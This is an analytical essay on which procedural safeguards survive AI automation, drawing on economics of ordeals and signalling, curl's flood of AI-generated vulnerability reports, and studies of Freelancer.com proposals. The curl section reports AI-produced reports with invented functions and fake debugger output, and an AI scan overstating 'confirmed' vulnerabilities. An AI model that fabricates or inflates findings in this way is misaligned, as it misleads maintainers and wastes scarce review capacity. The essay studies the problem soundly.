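# Effort, delay and independent approval: which procedural safeguards survive AI automation

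## Three ways a procedure slows a decision

Procedural friction is anything in a procedure that makes an action slower, more laborious or dependent on someone else's consent. Application forms, notice periods, second signatures and committee votes produce it. Most people experience it as a nuisance, and much of it is, but some of it is also a safeguard. It deters frivolous claims to an office that could never read them all, gives neighbours time to hear about a building before work starts, or lets an official stop a payment that looks wrong.

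Within a few years, language models have greatly reduced the labour of reading and writing that procedures require. A model can draft a complaint, a planning statement or a research paper in minutes, but it cannot shorten a sixty-day waiting period, and it does not by itself supply a committee's consent. One conjecture is therefore that safeguards that relied on labour will weaken first. Waiting periods and outside approvals would stay in force on paper, and if they lose their effect, it would be for other reasons. This conjecture has to be tested against evidence, and the results may well differ between software, hiring, science, regulation, policing and public procurement.

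The conjecture depends on distinguishing three kinds of friction. Effort-cost friction comes from the labour a step takes, and it shrinks as that labour becomes cheaper. A shop relies on it when it offers a $20 rebate to customers who fill in a form, cut the barcode off the box and post both, because many buyers never bother. Clock-time friction comes from a required waiting period, which working faster does not shorten. A couple who must give notice some weeks before their wedding still have to wait, however quickly they fill in the form. Independent-party friction comes from needing the agreement of a person or body that the applicant does not control. For example, a patient needs a doctor's prescription before a pharmacist will hand over certain drugs.

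A single step often combines all three. Suppose a developer wants permission to build a block of flats. Somebody has to draft the application, with drawings, a traffic study and a statement on drainage. The council advertises it for a set period so that neighbours can object. Then a committee votes. A tool that writes the traffic study in an afternoon shortens the drafting but doesn't change the advertising period or the vote.

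### How much of a delay is labour

A simple model adds up the parts:

T = E/s + W + R

Here T is the total time from start to decision, E the labour time without AI, s the factor by which AI speeds up that labour, W the required waiting time and R the time that independent reviewers take. In an invented example, the block of flats needs 500 days of preparation, 60 days of public notice and 90 days with the committee and its staff.

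| | No AI (s = 1) | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, E/s | 500 days (77%) | 50 days (25%) | 5 days (3%) |
| Waiting, W | 60 days (9%) | 60 days (30%) | 60 days (39%) |
| Review, R | 90 days (14%) | 90 days (45%) | 90 days (58%) |
| Total, T | 650 days | 200 days | 155 days |

Speeding up the labour tenfold makes the whole procedure a little over three times as fast. Another tenfold speed-up saves only 45 more days, and no speed-up of the labour can bring the total below W + R, or 150 days. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much the unaccelerated part of a job limits the speed-up of the whole.

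With AI, the notice period still lasts 60 days, but it becomes worth lobbying against because it makes up a larger share of the total time. Before AI, a developer who persuaded the council to abolish it would have saved 60 days out of 650, or 9%. Afterwards, the same change saves 60 days out of 200, or 30%.

The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the stages run one after another, but if the committee's staff read the file during the notice period, the total at s = 10 falls to 140 days. It also holds R fixed, which is doubtful because more developers will apply once drafting is easier, and the committee's queue will grow. R would have to reach 540 days, six times its old length, to cancel the gain for any one applicant and bring the total back to 650 days.

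### Effort as a filter

Labour does more than delay. An effort filter is the screening that occurs when a task is laborious enough to deter people with little to gain or little to offer. A person who is thinking of submitting something, say a grant proposal or a short story, has some chance p of success, would gain a benefit B from it, and must spend c to prepare it. Submitting pays when

p × B > c

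With a prize of $500 and a 4% chance of winning, a submission is worth 0.04 × $500 = $20 on average. If preparing it takes six hours that the writer values at $40 each, the cost c is $240 and she does not enter. If a language model lowers c to $5, she enters and gains $15 on average.

When entering costs $240, it is worthwhile only for people with a better than 48% chance of getting the $500. At a cost of $5, the cut-off falls to 1%. Without any cheating or change in the rules, an office that used to receive entries with about an even chance or better now also receives entries with much lower chances. Among entrants with a 4% chance, its staff must read an average of 25 submissions for each one they accept.

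The filter never tested merit, though. Someone with the same 4% chance at a $10,000 prize would have entered all along, since $400 exceeds $240, while someone with a 60% chance at $300 would have stayed away. The inequality also depends on people's own estimate of their chances, so a crank who rates himself at 90% easily clears the $240 threshold. And c varies from person to person, since the same page takes more effort for an applicant who writes in a second language than for one with an assistant.

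Economists worked out when a barrier of this sort is worth having long before language models existed. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, considered how a government should design welfare payments when it cannot observe who is needy and better-off people may pose as poor. They concluded that a restriction which hurts the intended recipient a little can hurt the impostor more, which allows the government to make a larger payment. In their worked example, the government caps a low earner's own income at 3.6 units, below the 4.375 he would otherwise have earned. The cap makes posing as a low earner less attractive to the high earner, so the government can raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575, and the low earner ends up slightly better off despite the cap.

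The limiting case in the paper is what Nichols and Zeckhauser call an ordeal, a pure loss that a claimant must bear to qualify. Tedious administrative procedures may be one example. Suppose a payment would give one claimant 100 utiles (units of wellbeing) and another only 10. An ordeal that takes away 11 utiles leaves the needier claimant 89 ahead and deters the other. This is the effort filter with p set to 1. If the ordeal falls to 9 utiles, both people claim, so a small reduction in the effort of filling in forms can end the sorting even when some of the ordeal remains.

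Eyal and Herlitz, who write on the ethics of ordeals, give long waiting times, travel and form-filling as examples from healthcare. AI makes form-filling easier but doesn't shorten the wait or the journey, so its effect on two clinics that both ration by ordeal could be quite different, depending on which ordeals they use.

Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition for all such barriers is that they must burden impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for. A similar condition governs the costly signal, an act that conveys information because it is easier for some senders than for others. A reader can infer from a carefully researched letter that the sender knows the subject, because an ignorant sender would have had far more trouble writing it. Once a model writes such letters for everyone with the same trivial effort, the reader can no longer make that inference.

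Even where the condition holds on average, it fails for some people. The paper discusses a little girl with viral encephalitis. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, would cover her only if she stayed in hospital, although she preferred to be at home and the hospital cost much more. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted the exception but still thought the rule might be efficient overall, because most people in great medical need would choose the hospital anyway and so lose nothing. This defence is about averages, so it offers little to a child in the same position who doesn't get a waiver.

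Some friction keeps people out regardless of whether they have something useful to contribute. In *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, Gao treats friction as a pillar of democracy but says language barriers exclude citizens from debate and public services. The European Union has 24 official languages, and machine translation removes one such barrier when it lets a Maltese speaker follow a debate held in French.

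### Why effort should go first

A waiting period or an approval usually exists because a statute, a contract or a code of practice requires it, and somebody has to amend or waive that text to remove the requirement. Often no such text requires the effort that a procedure takes.

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls this a "latent structural constraint", meaning a burden that arises from the current state of technology and prevents unwanted conduct, although nobody designed it to. A fence, by contrast, is an explicit structural constraint, because somebody put it up to keep people out. One of Surden's examples is the paper court record. One case can generate hundreds or thousands of documents, some of which contain social security numbers and financial details, and the public had a right to see them. But a snooper had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files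 and search through thousands of pages by hand, which was too laborious to do often or on a whim. That protection disappeared when courts put searchable documents on public websites.

Here a filing system changed, and nobody made a decision about privacy. If a legislature had repealed a privacy statute to the same effect, everyone would have known that people had lost a right. Surden argues that policymakers tend not to notice such constraints while they work, because an unwanted act that hardly ever happens attracts no attention. He also finds the constraints surprisingly strong. People can break a law and face the penalty afterwards, but a constraint that makes an act too difficult or expensive prevents it without police or courts. The constraints are also surprisingly fragile, because anything that makes the act easier or less expensive removes the barrier, often quite suddenly.

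Such obstacles also hinder people with good reasons to look, as when boxes of paper frustrated historians as well as snoopers. Surden therefore does not recommend restoring every lost obstacle. Lawmakers can ask which conduct they wanted to prevent and write a rule that covers less than the old obstacle did.

How far must a cost fall before it counts as gone? Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, tried to answer with figures for one activity, following a suspect's movements. Their starting point was *United States v. Jones*, a case of 2012 in which police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days and the Supreme Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches and seizures. Justice Alito remarked in a separate opinion that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional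 nor statutory, but practical". He gave no numbers. Bankston and Soltani supplied estimates for a covert operation lasting the same 28 days:

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

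Almost all of the difference in cost is labour, which the paper estimates at about $50 an hour for an FBI agent. Five cars need five agents around the clock, and the beeper still needs two. The GPS device needs two agents for two hours, to fit it and later remove it, plus a service fee of about $40 a month. Compared with the five cars, the beeper cut the cost by a factor of less than three, and GPS cut it by a factor of 770.

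Bankston and Soltani drew a rule of thumb from this. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of the method it replaces, courts should treat it as an intrusion on privacy and impose a legal limit to make up for the lost practical one. The beeper would pass under that rule and GPS would not, which matches how the Supreme Court treated the two. They concede that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They answer the complaint that the rule punishes the police for being efficient by saying that improvements in efficiency are welcome, but a radical increase in power without new safeguards is not. Their calculations omit the price of the equipment and the labour of going through the collected data. The second omission looks more important now than it did in 2014, because AI can do that work.

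The surveillance figures also show that effort can protect citizens from the state, just as it protected an office from applicants in the $500 prize example. The police did not have to abolish anything to get past that protection.

These points give a reason to expect effort to fail as a safeguard before delay or independent approval does, but they don't prove it. An institution would count against this conjecture if its laborious form still deterred weak applicants after drafting became nearly effortless, or if its waiting period or outside approval failed before its paperwork did. Institutions can also replace the lost effort with a financial cost, such as a deposit, to keep deterring weak applicants.

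### How delays and approvals fail

Requiring effort deters people. A delay deters hardly anyone who can plan ahead, but it gives others time to detect a problem and object. Only an independent party can withhold consent. Because these safeguards work differently, they also fail in different ways.

A delay fails most openly when someone in authority shortens it. Legislatures can cut notice periods, and many rules contain an expedited path that lets urgent cases skip a delay or an approval. An expedited path is sensible for a burst water main, but it becomes the ordinary route if applicants lose nothing by calling most of their cases urgent, and language models are good at writing plausible statements of urgency.

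The whole delay can also pass without anyone checking anything. A sixty-day notice period protects the neighbours only if one of them reads the notice, understands it and writes in. If developers draft ten times as many applications and the council posts ten times as many notices, each notice still runs for sixty days, but the neighbours have no more time to read them.

Approval has more weak points. The approver may have too much to read. An institution's review capacity is the reviewer time it has per period for reviewing at the depth it requires. When more work arrives than that capacity allows, either the queue lengthens or the reading gets shallower. Shallow reading leads towards nominal approval, in which someone signs without doing the examination that the signature should certify. A reviewer short of time may pass the work to an AI system. This could improve the review or be another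 form of nominal approval, depending on how good the system is and whether anyone looks at its output.

Even when both sides work carefully, a review may add little if the applicant drafts with a language model and the reviewer checks with the same model or a closely related one. The applicant and reviewer may then have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make errors on the same items. If the model drafts an application with a mistaken assumption about traffic, it will probably miss the mistake in review.

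Finally, whoever appoints the approver may replace one who refuses. A council leader with a majority can fill the planning committee with allies, who must still vote but will not refuse.

Most of these failures do not change the values in the time model. A committee that leaves a file untouched for 89 days and signs it on the ninetieth contributes the same R as one that studies it for three months. T measures how long a procedure takes, so an unchanged T is poor evidence that anyone is still being careful.

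Engineers have also built delays on purpose, as with speed bumps on roads, and their designs help show what keeps a delay in place. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects examples from engineering, a profession that normally puts speed first. The stock exchange IEX sends all its trading messages through 38 miles of coiled optical cable, which adds 350 microseconds, to deny very fast traders an advantage that its founders thought unfair. High-frequency traders reply that IEX is the unfair one.

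A phone's lock screen is an example of clock-time friction. On the iPhones that Ohm and Frankle describe, the first four wrong passcodes cause no delay. The fifth brings a wait of one minute, the sixth five minutes, the seventh and eighth fifteen minutes each, and the ninth an hour. A thief must therefore wait a total of 96 minutes before a tenth guess, and so must a machine that could try a million codes a second. The delays separate owners from thieves imperfectly, since some owners will mistype seven times and some thieves will guess right on the fifth attempt, but the manufacturer can adjust the intervals as it learns.

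Such a lock works even when nobody is watching, because it limits the number of guesses, whereas a public notice period has no effect unless somebody uses the time. Delays that limit attempts should therefore withstand automation better than delays that only give people time to object.

IEX's use of a physical cable helps guard against the other danger, that someone quietly shortens the wait. A few lines of code could have produced the same 350-microsecond delay for less money. But the exchange cannot remove 38 miles of glass fibre by editing software, and outsiders can time a message to check that the delay is still there. Ohm and Frankle count this persistence as a reason for customers to trust the exchange.

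Their collection also includes an effort filter for machines. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring the sender of every email to perform a small computation. Someone sending a few dozen messages would hardly notice, but a spammer could no longer send millions. The scheme requires computing time where older institutions required human labour, and its designers could increase the amount when they needed to.

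Ohm and Frankle present all this as the next step after Surden. When a technology removes a difficulty that had protected people, a regulator can require a delay designed to resemble it. They suggest that a face-recognition service should take at least four minutes to return a name, so that a stalker cannot identify a stranger who is walking past. They acknowledge that a stalker who can watch someone for an hour in a bar would require a longer delay. Their proposal assumes that a regulator has noticed the loss, which on Surden's account tends to happen late.

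*Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, stopped accepting new submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many people were pasting the magazine's story guidelines into a model and sending in the result. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* describes this as one example of a general problem. Institutions had relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit how much they received, and according to the essay, recipients can no longer keep up. It lists newspaper letters pages, academic journals, legislators, courts and employers among those affected. The essay gives no counts, so it shows how widespread the complaint has become but not how much worse the average submission is.

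Some institutions stopped accepting submissions, as *Clarkesworld* did at first. Others responded by using AI. Peer reviewers use it to assess papers that AI may have written, courts use it to sort filings, and employers use it to read applications. *Schneier on Security* describes these as arms races that the defenders will never fully win, and doubts that any editor or detector will be able to distinguish human from machine prose for long.

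The essay objects to fraud, such as a lobbyist sending many letters while posing as many citizens, not to writing becoming easier. Rich people could always hire someone to write their letters, and well-funded scientists could pay for help with their English, so a tool that gives everyone the same help takes away a privilege. The distinction between fraud and help is fair, but it is hard for a legislator's assistant to apply, because the assistant sees only that the letters are fluent and numerous.

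*Clarkesworld* later reopened and claimed to have an adequate way of telling human stories from machine ones, though nobody knows how long it will keep working. Schneier on Security expects that the lasting solution for outlets that want to publish only human writers will be to accept submissions only from authors they trust. Prior acquaintance with the editor would then limit submissions, as the labour of writing a story used to, and unknown authors would find it harder to get a good first story read.

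## Vulnerability reports to the curl project

A software project that stops reading reports from strangers may leave a vulnerability in its own code unfixed, whereas *Clarkesworld* risked only missing a good story when it closed to submissions. The maintainers of curl have faced this problem since 2025, and Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has published dates and figures for most of it.

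curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over networks. Manufacturers build it into phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Stenberg estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use, as Brockmeier reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave in Brussels. A vulnerability in curl, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, therefore matters to a great many people who have never heard of it. Each confirmed vulnerability gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue that companies use to find out what they need to patch.

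A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities privately. curl ran one from 2019 through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes, and offered from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) described how the security team, which then had seven members, handled a report. Someone on the team usually replied within an hour. Several members then tested the claim, which took from hours to several days, and most reports failed at this stage. For the few that passed, the team wrote a patch, traced the error to the change that had introduced it and published an advisory with the next release. The reporter could claim the money only after the advisory was published.

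Before AI, reporters also had to put in effort, because finding a flaw meant reading source code by eye, searching through it and writing special tools. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for an October 2026 talk, Stenberg presents the bounty as a way to persuade people to spend that time. For years it attracted a manageable number of reporters. His earlier tally, *curl bug-bounty stats*, lists 477 reports, about six a month, of which the team had confirmed 73 (about 15%). The average payment was $1,220. By the time the programme closed, it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000.

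### A reward without the labour

The reward had to be large enough to make skilled work worthwhile. Language models then removed the work of producing something that looked like a report, but the reward did not change. If a report has a one-in-25 chance of confirmation, its expected value to the sender is about $49 at the average payment. That is too little for days of reading C code, but it is good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot.

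One report from May 2025 claimed a new attack on curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. It included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails. The function described as faulty did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told his Brussels audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report. Debugger output used to be evidence of effort, because a reporter normally had to make the program fail to get any, but now a model could make it up.

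Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability, but that by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week* (16 January 2026), he noted that the team had received seven reports in one sixteen-hour period that month. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability.

He had already tried several ways of stopping the worthless reports without ending the payments. He added a question to the submission form requiring reporters to say whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Admitting AI use invited suspicion and a false denial was hard to disprove, so the question put honest reporters at a disadvantage. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day.

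Public shaming helped somewhat but didn't end the reports. Brockmeier doesn't explain why it didn't do more, but shame probably does little to deter people with throwaway accounts. It may not deter sincere reporters either. Stenberg said many people believe that a chatbot asked to find a security problem will have found one. None of these measures made a worthless report harder to write or reduced the payment if it happened to succeed.

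The curl project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project concluded that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

At the same time, the team moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site where it develops its code. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg explained why this was a mistake. GitHub sent the full text of confidential reports by ordinary email, and the team could not publish rejected reports there or label them as AI slop. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

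It is hard to tell from the order of events whether removing the reward worked. On 4 February Stenberg thought it might not make much difference. The worthless reports had largely stopped by the time curl returned to HackerOne in March, but he wondered whether the senders had just not found the new address. The reports did not resume after the return, which counts against that explanation. But a member of the Brussels audience had seen a 600% increase in reports to a project that had never paid for any, so money cannot have been the only motive. AI tools were also improving over the same months.

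### From false reports to valid ones

In April Stenberg declared the problem of false reports over. He wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the team was again confirming 15–16% of the reports it received, about the same share as before AI. A further 30% described ordinary bugs, according to *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, when the rate was already more than double that of earlier years.

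Nearly all the reports now involved AI. Stenberg could tell from their phrasing and from detailed duplicates that people working by hand would not have produced. When he asked on Mastodon, more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend. The poll was informal, but it helps explain the change in quality. Ending curl's bounty could not have improved the reports that the Linux kernel receives, so better tools must account for much of the change.

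Removing a reward can discourage people who send rubbish for money, but it does not help with valid reports, which the maintainers do not think they can refuse. Stenberg explained in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave users exposed, and that some maintainers sell support contracts that require them to provide secure releases. The team also discussed dismissing every low-severity flaw, but Stenberg pointed out in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the CVE programme has an appeals process, and that somebody else will issue an entry for a real vulnerability if curl refuses to.

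The limit is then the team's review capacity. If each report takes three hours, an assumed figure, one report a day takes 21 hours a week, or more than half of a full-time job. The same assumption gives these workloads for the rates that Stenberg and Elektroniktidningen have published:

| Period | Reports received | Hours a week at three hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty years, at the 477-report tally | 6 a month | 4 |
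| 2025 | one every 50 hours | 10 |
| Mid-April 2026 | one every 20 hours | 25 |
| Several days in October 2026 | about 10 a day | 210, if sustained |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | 24 |

Three hours is probably too low for a valid report. Several people usually look at each report, and Stenberg finds that better ones take more time. A false claim can be ruled out at the first check, but a true one leads to a patch, a search through the project's history and an advisory. By late May, with more than one report arriving a day, he was spending almost all his working time on them. In *The pressure*, a post from that month, he wrote that he was working more than ever, beyond his usual 50 hours a week, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

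More reviewers would help, but they are hard to find. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that much of the security team's work is confidential and needs a rare combination of advanced skills. He said several of his colleagues were already giving up evenings and weekends.

Checking findings can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg's October slides include an example from Contrast Security: an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent thirty minutes on each, a first look would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast sells security software and has an interest in making such comparisons, but the same calculation applies to any tool whose output people must check one item at a time.

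### A month without reports

The curl security team kept rejecting claims that did not hold up, although overloaded reviewers may be tempted to approve claims without checking them properly. In May the team received a scan of curl by Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the team accepted one of them as a low-severity flaw.

Instead, the team stopped accepting reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with support contracts. The organisation behind CVE had warned that its rules require an answer to some critical reports within 72 hours, but no such case arose. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers had rested and returned to features and documentation that the reports had crowded out. He could not yet rule out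 that attackers had benefited from the pause, though he said it would surprise him.

The pause was clock-time friction that protected the reviewers. The maintainers had feared a flood of reports when it ended, but only seven arrived in the first week, and the rate was still low in mid-August, according to Stenberg's August 2026 issues of *Daniel's week*. It is unclear what became of the reports that people would have sent in July. A general lull doesn't explain their absence very well, since Stenberg was also on the security teams of other projects that had not paused, and reports to those projects had hardly slowed.

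The relief did not last. The 14 October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for one release cycle, but about ten new reports then arrived each day over a weekend and the days after it. The number of confirmed flaws awaiting the next release rose from five to thirteen in eight days, according to the 16 October and 24 October 2026 issues of Stenberg's *Daniel's week*.

The team responded by opening most of the process to the public. Since 26 October, reporters have had to file anything of low or medium severity on GitHub, where everyone can read it. Only reports at the two higher levels stay private. Anyone may comment on a report while the team assesses it, and a convincing objection can reopen a verdict. Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers have slightly longer to exploit a flaw. He hopes to share the work among more people.

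There are signs that this is happening. In the 21 November issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg wrote that the project had merged code from over 200 people so far in 2026, more than in any previous year, and that volunteers were submitting fixes for publicly reported bugs. He was also spending more time reviewing these fixes. The help has therefore reduced the review load in one place but increased it in another, and the team now limits each contributor to two open code proposals at a time.

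The curl project has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In early November, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the team confirmed five (11%). It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was entirely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

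The 11% can't be compared directly with April's 15–16%, because the team had since raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. A stricter standard means the team writes fewer CVE entries and advisories, but someone still has to understand a report before classifying it as just a bug. Of the 45 findings, 41 did identify something to fix. Eleven were still waiting two weeks after the email arrived.

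curl's disclosure policy now also asks reporters for a little labour. They should explain the problem briefly in their own words, and curl tells them that it is their responsibility "to invest a few extra minutes" in making the message digestible. A model can write a brief message too, so this works as a courtesy and can hardly deter anyone who ignores it.

### What the old filter kept out

AI has also made curl safer by reducing the effort of searching for flaws. The first accurate report that appeared to rely on AI came from a Google team in August 2025, while curl was still receiving many false ones. The next month Joshua Rogers, a researcher working mostly with an AI analyser called ZeroPath, sent a list of more than two hundred possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes. Stenberg wrote in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that engineers at Aisle, another company, found 35 published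 vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or individual ever had. One of the 18 flaws that curl fixed in June 2026 had been in the code since March 2001, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*.

The maintainers already ran several conventional analysers continuously, but these generally need a working build of the program, and curl can be built in a huge number of combinations for over a hundred operating systems. The AI tools read the source directly, including parts that hardly any other analyser had examined. The effort filter had therefore kept out useful reports along with poor ones. Nobody could have measured that loss at the time, because there was no record of the reports that people never wrote.

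Most of the newly found flaws are minor. Many involve combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use, and Stenberg doubts that listing them in the CVE catalogue protects anyone. But Anthropic also found a flaw that the maintainers rated high severity, the first since 2023, and they brought the October release forward by two weeks to fix it.

The work of finding flaws had also held back attackers, much as paper files held back Surden's snoopers. Stenberg warned in April that attackers could use the same tools to find the same flaws before projects had time to fix them. Rejecting AI-assisted reports would not prevent this, and even a prompt fix protects only the users who have installed it.

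## Job applications on Freelancer.com

The curl team could test a vulnerability report against the code, even if that took hours. An employer can't test much in a job application until somebody has done the work, so he has to guess how good the applicant is from what she sends. When applications took effort to write, fewer people applied, as with any effort filter, and the employer could also infer something about an applicant from her effort.

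The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 that such a signal can be trusted when it takes little enough effort for able senders to find it worth sending, but too much for everyone else.

Suppose half the programmers who apply for a job are skilled, and an applicant can expect to earn $20 more if the employer thinks she is skilled. Writing a proposal that addresses the details of the job takes $10 worth of a skilled programmer's time, because she quickly sees what the job involves, and $30 worth of a weaker programmer's time. The skilled programmer therefore gains $10 by writing one, while the weaker programmer would lose $10 and sends a standard text instead. The employer can now tell them apart, even though the proposal itself is of no use to him.

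If a language model cuts the cost of a tailored proposal to $1 for everyone, both types of programmer write one. Half of the tailored proposals then come from able programmers, the same share as among all applicants, so the employer has no reason to pay extra for one. Halving the costs, to $5 and $15, has the same effect. The able programmer still spends less, but both costs are now below $20, so both types write a proposal.

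### What employers paid for tailoring

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this pattern on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short digital jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Using internal records from the company, they analysed about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a little past the middle of that period.

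The researchers measured tailoring by having a language model grade proposals against the job post on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Five questions concern tailoring, such as whether the applicant has read the details and understands the goal of the task. The other four concern general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions count double, and a proposal scores nothing on them if it is more than 96% identical to another by the same worker. The total runs from 0 to 18. In a check on a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

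The records also show how long each worker took between first clicking on a post and applying. Before ChatGPT the average was about a minute and a half, and when a given worker took longer, her proposal usually scored higher.

| Observed on the platform | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average score for tailoring and quality (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
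| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation more of the score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Higher chance of a five-star result per extra point of score | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

The last three figures in the right-hand column come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when employers had had time to adjust. By then a typical difference in tailoring was worth 42% less to them than before ChatGPT. By these estimates employers were still paying for tailoring, although the abstract reads as though they had stopped altogether.

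Employers once had good reason to pay for effort in an application. Among workers hired before ChatGPT with the same price, reputation and proposal score, those who had spent twice as long on the application were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to get a five-star rating. After ChatGPT the difference was still 3.2 points. Careful applicants continued to do better work, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. The rating comparisons leave out applicants who weren't hired, and the later period has only 1,659 usable cases.

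Employers also received more than twice as many applications per job. Unlike the curl maintainers, they could leave most of the extra ones unread.

### A simulated market without the signal

The records don't show how able the hired workers were, and AI may have changed the jobs as well as the applications. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT. They assumed that able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They estimated each worker's ability and her cost of doing the job from the price she asked and the time she spent on her proposal. They then simulated the same market with proposals that took no effort to write and carried no information, so employers had to go by price, reputation, country and when the worker applied.

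In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid fell by 5%, from $108.02 to $102.68, and employers filled 1.5% fewer jobs. Able workers tended to have somewhat higher costs, so less able workers won more often when price mattered more. The chance of being hired fell most, by 24%, for able workers with high costs. Reputation and other visible facts about workers could not replace the information lost from proposals, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

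Workers' total gain from the market fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time on writing. Employers' gain rose by less than 1%, since lower wages roughly offset the weaker work, and the market as a whole lost 1%. Although employers had relied on the signal, losing it barely affected them, so they have little reason to pay for a replacement.

These results describe a market in which tailoring has lost all its value, while on the real platform it had lost less than half. The simulation also holds the number of applicants fixed, so it leaves out the many extra applications. The estimates of ability are based on effort, so a capable programmer who always puts little effort into proposals counts as a weak one.

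### The platform's own writing tool

In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a button that drafts a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans got the tool, so the paper compares the change in their applications with the change in everyone else's. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable model than the original ChatGPT, a month earlier. The comparison relies on GPT-4's effect having settled by the launch.

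Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post. Access to the tool raised this measure by 19% on average, and using it more than doubled the measure. Workers who had previously sent generic proposals gained the most. Workers whose earlier proposals were one standard deviation better than average gained less than half as much as the average worker.

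Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 5%. Cui and colleagues treat this gain as only suggestive, because plausible departures from their assumptions would remove it.

Meanwhile, tailoring became less predictive of whom employers chose. Its link with callbacks weakened by 52%, starting in the first month, and its link with job offers disappeared. Among proposals written without the tool, the link with callbacks weakened by 36%. Workers may have used ChatGPT for some of these, but those who still wrote by hand probably also lost some of the benefit of tailoring. Employers who had hired on the platform before gave tailoring 51% less weight, compared with 28.5% less among those who had not.

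Instead, employers paid more attention to reputation, the platform's score for past jobs and reviews. The link between reputation and callbacks grew 22% stronger. Over about five months, Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled. Wages were lower in the simulated market, but in the real one the signal still partly worked and employers had a usable substitute for it.

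Workers were still more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing the AI's draft. They sent more than three-quarters of drafts within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is large relative to the average of 0.44%. The editing may not be the cause, since people may take more care over jobs that suit them.

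### When AI could sharpen a signal

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) argue in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that when AI makes applications easier to write, the difference between good and bad applicants can shrink or grow, depending on who gains more from AI. Suppose that without AI an expert's letter scores six out of ten and a novice's scores four. If AI adds one point for the expert and three for the novice, both letters score seven. If the expert knows what to ask for and gains three points while the novice gains one, the scores are nine and five, and the gap doubles.

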